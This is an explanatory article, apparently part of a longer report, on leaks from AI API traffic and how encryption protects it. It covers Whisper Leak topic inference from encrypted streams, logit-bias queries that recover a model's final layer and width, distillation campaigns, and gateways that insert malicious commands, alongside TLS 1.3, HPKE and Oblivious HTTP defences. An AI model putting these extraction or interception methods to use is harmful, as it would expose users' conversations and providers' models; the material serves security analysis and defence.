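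A service that sends several tokens in each message hides their individual lengths. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that an observer could often still recognise a topic from the overall pattern of message sizes and timing.

Whisper Leak tested one topic, whether money laundering is legal, using 100 versions of the question written with the help of a language model. The researchers sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted traffic. They then trained classifiers to tell the money-laundering conversations from the rest, and tested them on versions of the question left out of the training.

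Each classifier was scored on how many target conversations it caught and how many of its alarms were correct. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier for each model scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models, between 82% and 84% on Google's Gemini models, and 71% and 78% on the two Amazon Nova models.

In practice, an attacker's main difficulty is false alarms, because very few conversations are about any one topic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore considered a case in which only about one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an attacker could identify a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms.

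The test was too small to support such a precise claim. For four of the models, the projected share of correct alarms falls from 100% to 10.5% when the attacker tries to catch half of the target conversations instead of a fifth. One false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions would produce this drop, and 2,340 is almost exactly a fifth of the Quora questions. So "no false alarms" apparently means none in about 2,340 conversations, and the true rate could still be as high as one in 780 at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker watching 10,000 conversations for one target would get about 13 false alarms and would usually miss the target.

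McDonald and Bar Or caution that these figures are projections. They also say a real attacker might do better, because the classifiers improved with more data and an observer could watch the same person over many conversations. But the test used a single topic and single questions, so it does not show how well a classifier would distinguish money laundering from other legal subjects.

### Padding and batching

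McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft add an "obfuscation" field containing random text of varying length to each streamed message. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a similar field in Mistral's responses.

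McDonald and Bar Or measured this random padding on Azure. They also used recorded traffic to simulate two other defences: batching, which groups tokens into larger messages, and fake packets sent at random moments. All three tests used GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | Classifier's score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% |
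| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Batching worked much better for most of the other models in the simulation. But Alibaba's models already sent an average of 4.4 tokens per message, and the classifiers still scored about 99% on them. Padding hides only the sizes of messages, so their timing remains visible. Fake packets partly disguise both, but typically double or triple the traffic.

Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk on Azure. This may be right, since even a small loss of accuracy can produce many more false alarms when targets are rare. But McDonald and Bar Or do not report the false-alarm rate with padding switched on, and a score of 92.9% is still far better than guessing.

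iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used Whisper Leak against real users. This is weak reassurance, because recording packets leaves no trace that the user or provider could find.

Patterns in encrypted traffic can also show which model is answering. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten open models. Their classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time (guessing would give 10%) and the type of prompt, such as mathematics or programming, 76.7% of the time (guessing would give about 17%). They ran the models on their own server and trained the classifier on the same ten models, so an observer of a busy commercial service would probably do worse.

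Some methods of speeding up a model leak more information. In speculative decoding, a faster process guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them, so easy passages arrive in larger bursts. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study in which an observer used these bursts to tell which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. When the model's answers varied little, the observer was right 78% to 100% of the time, depending on the method. With more varied answers, accuracy on one method fell to 24%, compared with 2% for random guessing. The researchers also extracted text from a confidential collection of documents that one system used to make its guesses. This exposed the provider's own data, but not the model's weights.

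Sending messages of equal size at a constant rate would hide almost all of these patterns, but it adds substantial delay and traffic. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) cites measurements on Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, in which one such defence increased delays by 78% and traffic by 135%. Turning streaming off, as Microsoft suggests to users with sensitive questions, adds less overhead. The user then waits for the complete answer, and an observer sees only its total length and how long it took. Even these can reveal information. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier research that inferred the target language of a translation from the response time.

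## What can be learned about a model from its API responses?

Some API responses deliver a model file, and anyone who reads one has the whole model. Others list the probabilities of possible next tokens, which may let a customer work out a small part of the weights. Most contain only text, which does not reveal the weights but can help a competitor train a model that behaves similarly.

### Downloads that contain the model

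Anyone who can decrypt the connection while a server or engineer downloads a model can save the file and run it, unless the owner encrypted the file before uploading it. They need the whole file, because a model with missing layers does not work.

A developer whose model runs on phones sends the model file to every user. Some apps include it in the installation package, while others download it later to keep the package small. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from US and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models at all, so anyone could copy them out of the app.

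Sun and colleagues then ran apps with encrypted models and searched the phone's memory for the decrypted versions. They extracted 18 different models, which 347 apps used, since many developers buy the same model from one supplier. Those 347 apps are 43% of the apps with protected models, although the paper's abstract gives a success rate of 66%. Most of the models were commercial products for tasks such as recognising faces and reading bank cards.

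These figures are from 2020, and developers may protect their models better now. But a phone still has to decrypt a model to run it, and the phone's owner controls the phone. The study took models from app packages and memory and did not test interception. A network eavesdropper would have a harder task than the owner, who already has the file and the means to decrypt it.

### How token probabilities reveal the last layer

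A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the model on its own servers and sending customers only the answers. A language model picks each token of an answer from a fixed vocabulary, which for GPT-4 has about 100,000 entries. The model's last layer gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text.

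Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed how a customer can use such probabilities to recover the last layer. Just before that layer, the model has turned the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h. The last layer multiplies h by a matrix of weights, W, to get the list of scores, z:

z = Wh

W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in h. The length of h, called the model's width, is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. The 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Its 32,000 scores all depend on the 8,192 numbers in h, which limits the combinations of scores that can occur.

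A toy model with four tokens and a width of two shows why this matters. Suppose its final matrix is:

| Token | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | −1 |

An attacker sends three prompts and sees only the scores in the last column below:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores for A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
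| 3 | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5) |

The third list of scores is the second minus the first, so it adds nothing new. However many prompts the attacker sends, every new list will be some combination of the first two. The attacker can conclude that the model's width is two.

The attacker can also write the first two lists side by side:

| Token | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
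| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 5 |

This is W multiplied by a two-by-two matrix, G, whose columns are the first two hidden vectors. It preserves the relations between tokens. In both matrices, for example, the row for C is the sum of the rows for A and B. But the attacker cannot work out G, because a model with the matrix WG and hidden vectors G⁻¹h would produce exactly the same scores:

(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh

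The attack therefore recovers the final matrix only up to an invertible transformation. Carlini and colleagues proved that an attacker cannot resolve this ambiguity from scores alone if the model is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues used the standard technique of singular value decomposition to measure how much each independent direction contributes to the scores, and looked for a sudden drop. The number of directions before the drop matched the model's width to within one for five of six open models. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, because the other 11 dimensions contributed almost nothing.

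### Extracting the scores from a commercial API

Commercial APIs did not return the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the scores of up to 300 tokens to make the model use those tokens more or less often.

An attacker can add a large bias, B, to four unlikely tokens so that they join the usual favourite, R, in the top five. If y is the log probability that the API returns, then for each of the four tokens, i:

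z<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>R</sub> = y<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>R</sub> − B

Softmax shifts all the log probabilities in one response by the same amount, so the shift cancels out in the subtraction. The attacker then moves on to the next four tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes about 25,000 queries for a single prompt, and recovering the matrix takes at least as many prompts as the model's width. Finding only the width takes far fewer queries, because the attacker needs scores for only slightly more tokens than the width.

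With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

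OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) uses the same weakness to estimate the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, and estimates the cost at under $1,000.

The final matrix is a small part of a large model. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the share is about 1.9%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, and no immediate practical use for the final layer. The width is more informative because it gives a competitor an idea of the model's total size.

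### What still works

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other measures, the researchers suggested refusing requests that ask for both a logit bias and probabilities, because having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper.

The attack still works when the API hides the probabilities. An attacker can raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, and the bias needed shows the gap between its score and the top token's. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when the API returned five probabilities. For a model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000, extracting the complete matrix would take about three billion queries. Providers could prevent this by replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens, but customers who use the bias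 for legitimate purposes would lose it.

In June 2025, OpenAI's API still let users set a logit bias and see the log probability of the most likely token, according to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025). The paper explains how to work out other tokens' probabilities with these two features, but its purpose is to reconstruct a hidden prompt, such as the instructions a company gives its chatbot.

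*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) reports recovering a 512-by-64 matrix (32,768 numbers), again up to an invertible transformation, from responses that contained only the chosen tokens. The model was tiny, so the experiment does not show what an attack on a commercial service would cost.

The same paper identifies a leak caused by rounding. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the chosen token, so with exact arithmetic, responses would not reveal that amount. But computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones. With a carefully chosen bias, two lists of scores that differ only by a constant can round differently and lead to different tokens.

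### Training an imitation on the text

A competitor can also use text-only responses. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many prompts and trains another model to produce similar answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

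In that February 2026 disclosure, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic.

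Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators on 10 June. It wrote that operators linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which would not look unusual for a programmer. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt.

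Anthropic says it identified the first three companies from network addresses, details attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. For example, it says some of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic has not published this evidence, so outsiders cannot check the attribution or the counts. It also competes with the companies it accuses.

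### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The table compares their claims with Anthropic's counts. The details for Z.AI come from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

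| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Used Claude and Gemini models to improve M2 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its own models |
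| StepFun | No figure | Used Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4 |
| Z.AI | No figure | Used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop reasoning |

According to the agencies, the companies share premium subscriptions among teams of developers and buy access through a grey market of gateways known as "transfer stations". If a provider blocks one route, their software automatically switches to another.

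The dates given for DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies list models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Output from GPT-5 could have helped train only later versions.

The agencies also conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. Scale does not show how much the responses improved the finished models, which would have to be measured by comparing models trained with and without them. The agencies have a better case when they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading. If DeepSeek did train on American models' answers, that figure leaves out the cost of producing those answers.

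Shepard (2026) reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that none of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment. Moonshot declined a request for comment from the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

China's commerce ministry did respond, calling the accusations groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers use around the world, including in the US. It also threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

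The ministry is right that the practice is not limited to Chinese companies. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, as Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports. But this does not address the allegation that the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to get around the providers' restrictions.

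The agencies advise providers to watch for accounts that run around the clock or reach their maximum usage as soon as they open. Help Net Security reports that providers can then give suspected distillers answers that are less useful for training, or send their requests to a weaker model without telling them. An honest customer who came under suspicion would also get worse answers without knowing why.

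### Intercepted answers and chosen questions

Someone who intercepts API traffic could also collect a large amount of it and train a model on it. Liu and colleagues set up decoy gateways that received two billion tokens of other people's traffic. Unlike a customer, though, an interceptor can't choose the questions, which matters for both kinds of extraction.

To recover a model's last layer, an attacker needs thousands of scores for the same prompt, and gets them by resending it with different logit biases. An interceptor might see the top five probabilities if the customer asked for them. Almost any final matrix of the right width could produce those five scores, given a suitable hidden vector, so they are not enough to recover the layer. Intercepting more conversations does not help, because each new prompt brings a new hidden vector and only five more scores.

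A customer who uses API responses to train another model, which is called distillation, can choose prompts that target that model's weaknesses. Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which produced training material that ordinary conversations might not contain. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

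A customer can also have the strong model grade answers and use the grades to train a new model. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria for this purpose. Recorded conversations are of little use for this, because the grades have to be for answers the new model has just produced.

An interceptor does not need an account, which the provider could notice and close. But TLS stops interceptors who have no access to a machine where the connection is decrypted. Neither TLS nor stronger encryption can keep responses from a paying customer, whose own software must decrypt them to display them. The provider can only limit what it puts in the responses or refuse to serve the customer.

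### Why an imitation is not a copy

The text of API responses records what a model did with particular prompts, not its weights, and many different sets of weights could give the same answers. If each of Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges produced 3 kilobytes of text, the total would be about 86 GB, more than half the size of the 140 GB example model, but that text still would not determine the weights. Even in the toy model, where the attacker sees every score exactly, more than one final matrix could produce those scores.

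Researchers judge an extracted model by its accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy means performing as well as the original on a certain kind of task, and fidelity means giving nearly the same output for every possible input. Distillation mainly aims for accuracy. Carlini and colleagues note that methods for copying an entire network with high fidelity work only on small, simple networks and do not scale to commercial language models.

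An imitation can therefore do well at the tasks its developer chose and differ from the original on others. A White House memo in April 2026 said distilled models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Such models could still fall short on tasks that were not tested.

The imitator also needs a capable starting model and the computing power to train it, while a thief who has the weights needs neither. Unlike a stolen copy, an imitation does not automatically include the original's safeguards. An imitation trained only on answers about programming may never learn to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep such safeguards.

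## What does TLS 1.3 protect, and what does payload encryption add?

A gateway between a user and a model can read the conversation even if every TLS connection along the path is secure. Payload encryption adds a second layer inside TLS that only the intended recipient can remove. How much it helps depends on where the recipient keeps the decryption key and how the sender learned which key to encrypt with.

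### The TLS 1.3 handshake

A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the two computers agree on keys and the server proves its identity. The current specification, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), came out in July 2026. It updates the 2018 original and is compatible with software written for that version.

Suppose a customer's software (the client) connects to a model provider's API (the server). They exchange these messages:

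1. ClientHello: the client sends a random number, a list of the ciphers it supports, and a key share, which is the public half of a key pair it has just generated.
2. ServerHello: the server chooses a cipher and sends a key share of its own. Both computers can now calculate the same secret, and they encrypt everything they send from here on.
3. EncryptedExtensions: the server sends any remaining settings.
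4. Certificate: the server sends the certificate for its domain.
5. CertificateVerify: the server signs the handshake so far with the private key that matches the certificate.
6. Finished: the server sends a tag computed from the handshake so far and a key derived from the shared secret.
7. Client's Finished: the client checks the certificate, the signature and the tag, and replies with a tag of its own. It can then send the prompt.

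The key shares let the two computers agree on a secret that an eavesdropper cannot work out. In the original method, Diffie-Hellman, both computers start from two public numbers, such as 2 and 29. The client picks a secret number, here 5, raises 2 to that power, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 29. The server does the same with its own secret, 12:

2⁵ mod 29 = 3 (the client's key share)

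2¹² mod 29 = 7 (the server's key share)

Each then raises the other's key share to the power of its own secret, and both get the same result:

7⁵ mod 29 = 16

3¹² mod 29 = 16

An eavesdropper sees 2, 29, 3 and 7, and can easily try every possible secret because the numbers are so small. TLS usually does an equivalent calculation on an elliptic curve with secrets of about 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse it on today's computers.

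The computers combine the shared secret with a hash of the handshake messages to derive several keys, and they encrypt data with these keys rather than with the secret itself. Each direction has its own keys, and the handshake uses different keys from the data that follows.

After the ServerHello, the client shares a secret with someone but does not yet know who. The server proves its identity with a signature that only the holder of the private key matching its certificate can produce. The certificate alone is not enough, because anyone can copy it. The signature also covers the key shares. If an attacker in the middle carried out one key exchange with the client and another with the server, the key shares would differ, so the client would reject the server's signature from the other connection.

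The Finished tags confirm that both computers have the same keys and the same record of the handshake messages. If an attacker removed the strongest ciphers from the client's list, for example, the tags would not match and the connection would fail.

The server can also ask the client for a certificate, but most APIs rely on an API key sent inside the encrypted request. Any intermediate machine that terminates TLS can therefore read the customer's API key as well as the prompt.

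### What changed from TLS 1.2

TLS 1.2 allowed the client to choose a secret, encrypt it with the public key in the server's certificate, and send it. Anyone who recorded the connection and later stole the server's private key could decrypt the secret and then the whole conversation. A server may use the same private key for months or years, so one theft could expose a large archive of traffic.

In TLS 1.3, the server uses its certificate's private key only to sign, and the shared secret comes from temporary key pairs that both computers can discard. Someone who steals the private key can impersonate the server in new connections but cannot decrypt recorded ones. This property, called forward secrecy, was optional in TLS 1.2, but TLS 1.3 provides it in every key exchange that uses public keys. The 2026 edition of the TLS 1.3 standard also forbids reusing a key share in another connection.

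TLS 1.3 allows only authenticated encryption, and it encrypts the server's certificate, which TLS 1.2 sent unencrypted. The ClientHello is still readable and usually names the server, so an observer can often tell which AI service someone is using.

TLS 1.3 and QUIC, a newer protocol built on the same handshake, carried 93.89% of web traffic in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). The figure comes from Cloudflare, which runs a large content delivery network, and covers all kinds of websites and software, so it does not show how many connections to AI services still use TLS 1.2.

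### The replay risk of early data

During a connection, the server can give the client a ticket for a new key derived from the handshake. When the client reconnects, the two computers can use this pre-shared key instead of a certificate to prove who they are. They can also exchange new key shares, which keeps forward secrecy. If they don't, anyone who later obtains the pre-shared key can decrypt the new connection.

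The client can even send its request with the ClientHello, before the server replies. This early data saves a round trip, but Rescorla warns that its protection is weaker. In an ordinary connection, the keys depend on a new random number from the server, so an attacker can't replay recorded messages in another connection. The keys for early data depend only on the pre-shared key and what the client sends, so an attacker can copy the encrypted request and send it again, and the server may carry it out twice.

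An attacker who replays a request sent as early data cannot read the request or the answer, but the customer might pay for the same prompt twice. A repeated request to delete a file or start a training job could do more harm. Servers can limit replays, for example by remembering recent requests, or refuse early data. An inference API loses little by refusing it, because early data usually saves a small fraction of a second and a model often takes several seconds to answer.

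### Recording now to decrypt later

Forward secrecy does not protect recorded traffic against a future quantum computer. A large enough one could work out the temporary secrets from the key shares, which are readable in any recording of the handshake. An attacker can therefore store encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later if such a computer is built.

The common defence is a hybrid key exchange, X25519MLKEM768. It combines X25519, an elliptic-curve method, with ML-KEM, a method that NIST standardised to resist quantum computers. The client sends an ML-KEM public key along with its usual X25519 key share. The server generates a second secret, encrypts it with that public key, and returns it. The client and server derive their keys from both secrets, so an attacker has to break both methods. If researchers find a flaw in ML-KEM, which is much newer, the connection is still as secure as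 it would be with X25519 alone.

The hybrid exchange increases the client's key share from 32 bytes to 1,216 and the server's from 32 to 1,120. The extra data is negligible compared with the size of most conversations.

The same change is less urgent for certificates. A quantum computer could forge a server's signature in a new connection, but the forgery would not help anyone decrypt earlier connections.

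Client support for the hybrid post-quantum key exchange rose from under 3% at the start of 2024 to over 60% in February 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026). TechnologyChecker puts it at 57.3% of requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32% a year earlier, but includes automated traffic, which Cloudflare's figure may leave out. Most API calls come from programs, whose support depends on the version of their encryption library. OpenSSL, a widely used library, has enabled the hybrid exchange by default since version 3.5.0, so a program built on an older version may not use it.

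Cloudflare's customers have been slower to upgrade their own servers. When a user requests something Cloudflare has not stored, Cloudflare opens a second connection to the customer's server, and only about 10% of those servers supported the hybrid exchange in February 2026. Even a server that supports it may still use an older method. A conversation can therefore have post-quantum protection between the user and Cloudflare but not between Cloudflare and the customer's server, so an attacker who can record the second connection does not need to break the first.

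Nobody knows when a sufficiently powerful quantum computer will exist. Cloudflare has moved its target for full post-quantum security to 2029 because of recent advances in quantum hardware and software, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*. The danger depends on how long the information stays sensitive. A conversation about someone's health may still matter in 20 years, but the weights of today's models will probably be obsolete by then.

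### Ways around TLS

TLS is designed to withstand an attacker who controls the whole network, but it only protects data between the two ends of a connection. Attackers can get around it without breaking any encryption.

If a programmer has turned off certificate checks, the client completes the handshake with any server that answers, including an attacker's. The attacker's signature is valid for the attacker's own certificate, and the program never checks whose certificate it is. TLS cannot prevent this because its specification leaves other protocols and software to interpret certificates.

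The computer may also trust an extra certificate authority, added by an employer for its inspection proxy or by malware with administrator rights. A false certificate issued by that authority then passes the client's usual checks. Some applications prevent this by accepting only particular keys for a server, which is called pinning, but pinning also blocks legitimate inspection proxies.

An intruder on the customer's machine or the inference server can read the text before encryption or after decryption, and no change to TLS would prevent this.

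TLS may end before the message reaches the intended recipient, as it does at a content delivery network or a third-party gateway. Every certificate check still succeeds, because the customer's software really is connected to the gateway. Payload encryption is mainly meant for this situation.

### How HPKE encrypts a message

Hybrid Public Key Encryption, or HPKE, is a standard way to encrypt a message for someone whose public key the sender already knows. It is hybrid because it uses public-key cryptography to set up a key and faster symmetric encryption for the message. (This has nothing to do with the hybrid key exchange in TLS.) Barnes, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Hybrid Public Key Encryption*, divide the work into these steps:

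1. The sender generates a temporary key pair and combines its private half with the recipient's public key to get a shared secret.
2. The sender derives an encryption key, a starting nonce and an export secret from the shared secret. This step can include a description of the message's purpose.
3. The sender encrypts the message with authenticated encryption, usually AES-GCM.
4. The sender transmits the encrypted message with the temporary public key.
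5. The recipient combines that public key with its own private key, gets the same shared secret, and decrypts the message.

The toy numbers from the TLS handshake work here too. If the recipient's private number is 12, its public key is 7. A sender who picks 5 calculates 7⁵ mod 29 = 16 and sends 3 with the message, and the recipient calculates 3¹² mod 29 = 16. Unlike the handshake keys, the recipient's key is not temporary. The sender can therefore encrypt without waiting for a reply, but HPKE does not have full forward secrecy. Anyone who steals the recipient's private key can decrypt every recorded message that used it.

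A sender can encrypt several messages after one setup. HPKE combines the starting nonce with a counter, so each message gets a different nonce.

An application could put the model's name in the additional data, which authenticated encryption leaves readable but protects against tampering. A gateway could then read the name for billing, but decryption would fail if the gateway changed it.

In HPKE's basic mode, the recipient can't tell who sent the message, because anyone can use a public key. An API would still need to check the customer's API key, which can be sent inside the encrypted message.

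The published HPKE standard includes only elliptic-curve methods for setting up the shared secret, so a quantum computer could break them. Barnes and colleagues' 2026 draft of a new edition describes HPKE as post-quantum secure if the application pairs it with a post-quantum method. The draft was still awaiting approval in August 2026. Until services adopt such a method, a gateway could store encrypted payloads and decrypt them later with a quantum computer. Using the hybrid exchange on both of the gateway's TLS connections would not prevent this, because the gateway removes TLS itself.

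### One request through an untrusted gateway

Oblivious HTTP is a standard that uses HPKE to send a web request through an intermediary that cannot read it. Thomson and Wood, in *Oblivious HTTP*, call this intermediary a relay. Suppose a third-party AI gateway acts as the relay, and the model's provider supports the standard:

1. The customer's application obtains the provider's public key from a source it trusts.
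2. It encrypts the whole request with HPKE, including the prompt and the customer's API key for the provider.
3. It sends the result to the AI gateway over TLS.
4. The AI gateway removes TLS and finds an encrypted payload. It learns who sent the payload, when, how large it is and where it should go, and forwards it to the provider over a second TLS connection.
5. The provider's server decrypts the payload and runs the model.
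6. The server derives a new key from the export secret and a random number, encrypts the response with it, and sends back the encrypted response and the random number.
7. The AI gateway forwards the response. The application derives the same key and decrypts it.

The AI gateway never has the export secret, so it cannot read or forge the response. If it changes even one bit, the application rejects the response. This stops a gateway from inserting malicious commands. Liu and colleagues tested 428 gateways and found nine that did this. A gateway also cannot secretly pass the request to a cheaper model from another company, because only the provider can decrypt the request.

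The encryption adds very little data. With X25519 and AES-128-GCM, the encrypted request has a 7-byte header, a 32-byte temporary public key and a 16-byte tag:

7 + 32 + 16 = 55 bytes

The response needs only a 16-byte random number and a 16-byte tag, or 32 bytes.

### JSON Web Encryption and Oblivious HTTP

JSON Web Encryption, or JWE, is an older standard for encrypting a single message. Its usual form is a line of text with five parts: a readable header, an encrypted data key, a nonce, the ciphertext and a tag. A programmer can encrypt the prompt this way and put the result in one field of an ordinary API request. The gateway can then read the model's name and billing details but not the prompt.

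| | JSON Web Encryption | Oblivious HTTP |
|---|---|---|
| What it encrypts | One message, or part of a request | A whole web request and its response |
| Key for the reply | The application has to arrange it | Both sides derive it from the request |
| What the gateway can read | Anything outside the encrypted field | Sender, destination, time and size |
| Hides the customer's network address from the provider | Not part of the standard | Yes, if a separate company runs the relay |

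JWE is easier to fit into an existing gateway, which needs some readable fields to choose a provider and charge the customer. But it specifies only the message format, so developers have to design the reply and the protection against replays themselves.

*Use of Hybrid Public Key Encryption (HPKE) with JSON Web Encryption (JWE)* (Reddy, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for using HPKE inside JWE. The post-quantum version is at an earlier stage. As of May 2026, the names software would use to select post-quantum methods were still in a draft, *JOSE HPKE PQ & PQ/T Algorithm Registrations* (2026).

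Oblivious HTTP does more, but part of it is poorly suited to AI services. It is designed to prevent the server from identifying who sent a request or linking requests from the same person. Thomson and Wood say this is useful only if the requests themselves do not reveal that they are linked. A chat application usually sends the earlier conversation with each new prompt, and often an API key too, so the provider can easily link the requests. The protection from the gateway still works.

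### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses payload encryption in Private Cloud Compute, a service it announced in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple, the user's device encrypts each request for particular servers after checking attestations that they run software Apple has listed in a public log. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, and Apple's load balancers forward the request but cannot decrypt it.

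With this design, payload encryption helps protect prompts from the service's own operator. If Apple's staff changed a server's software to record prompts, the server could no longer produce an attestation that users' devices would accept. But Apple also designs the servers' chips, so users have to trust Apple for both the service and the hardware that checks it.

### When the second layer helps

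Suppose an application encrypts its prompts for the inference server, and only that server has the private key. The table shows who can read the prompts with TLS alone and with payload encryption added.

| Who is trying to read the prompts | TLS alone | TLS and payload encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Someone recording network traffic | Unreadable | Unreadable |
| An attacker whose false certificate the application accepts | Readable | Unreadable if the application has the right public key |
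| An employer's inspection proxy | Readable | Unreadable if the application has the right public key |
| A third-party gateway | Readable | Unreadable if the application has the right public key |
| The provider's content delivery network | Readable | Unreadable if the application has the right public key |
| An intruder on the inference server | Readable | Readable |
| An intruder on the customer's machine | Readable | Readable |

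Payload encryption adds much less protection if the customer connects directly to a server that holds both the TLS key and the payload key, because an intruder on that server can read the text either way. The extra layer would still help if someone had turned off certificate checks, but turning them back on is simpler.

A provider can also lose most of the benefit of payload encryption by decrypting too early. If the load balancer removes both TLS and payload encryption, the text is readable there and on every machine behind it. Payload encryption still prevents a third-party gateway from reading prompts, but it no longer limits how many of the provider's own systems can read them.

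Decrypting payloads only after they pass the gateway keeps them unreadable in the gateway's logs. If the gateway records every request for debugging, an intruder who gets into the log can read only the fields that the application left unencrypted. The inference server may keep its own readable log, which needs separate protection.

Payload encryption adds little on the network, where TLS is already strong. It is useful at the gateway and the content delivery network, where TLS has already ended. A provider could instead remove both, but it would lose the content delivery network's protection from large attacks, and customers would lose the convenience of reaching many models through one service.

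### Getting the right public key

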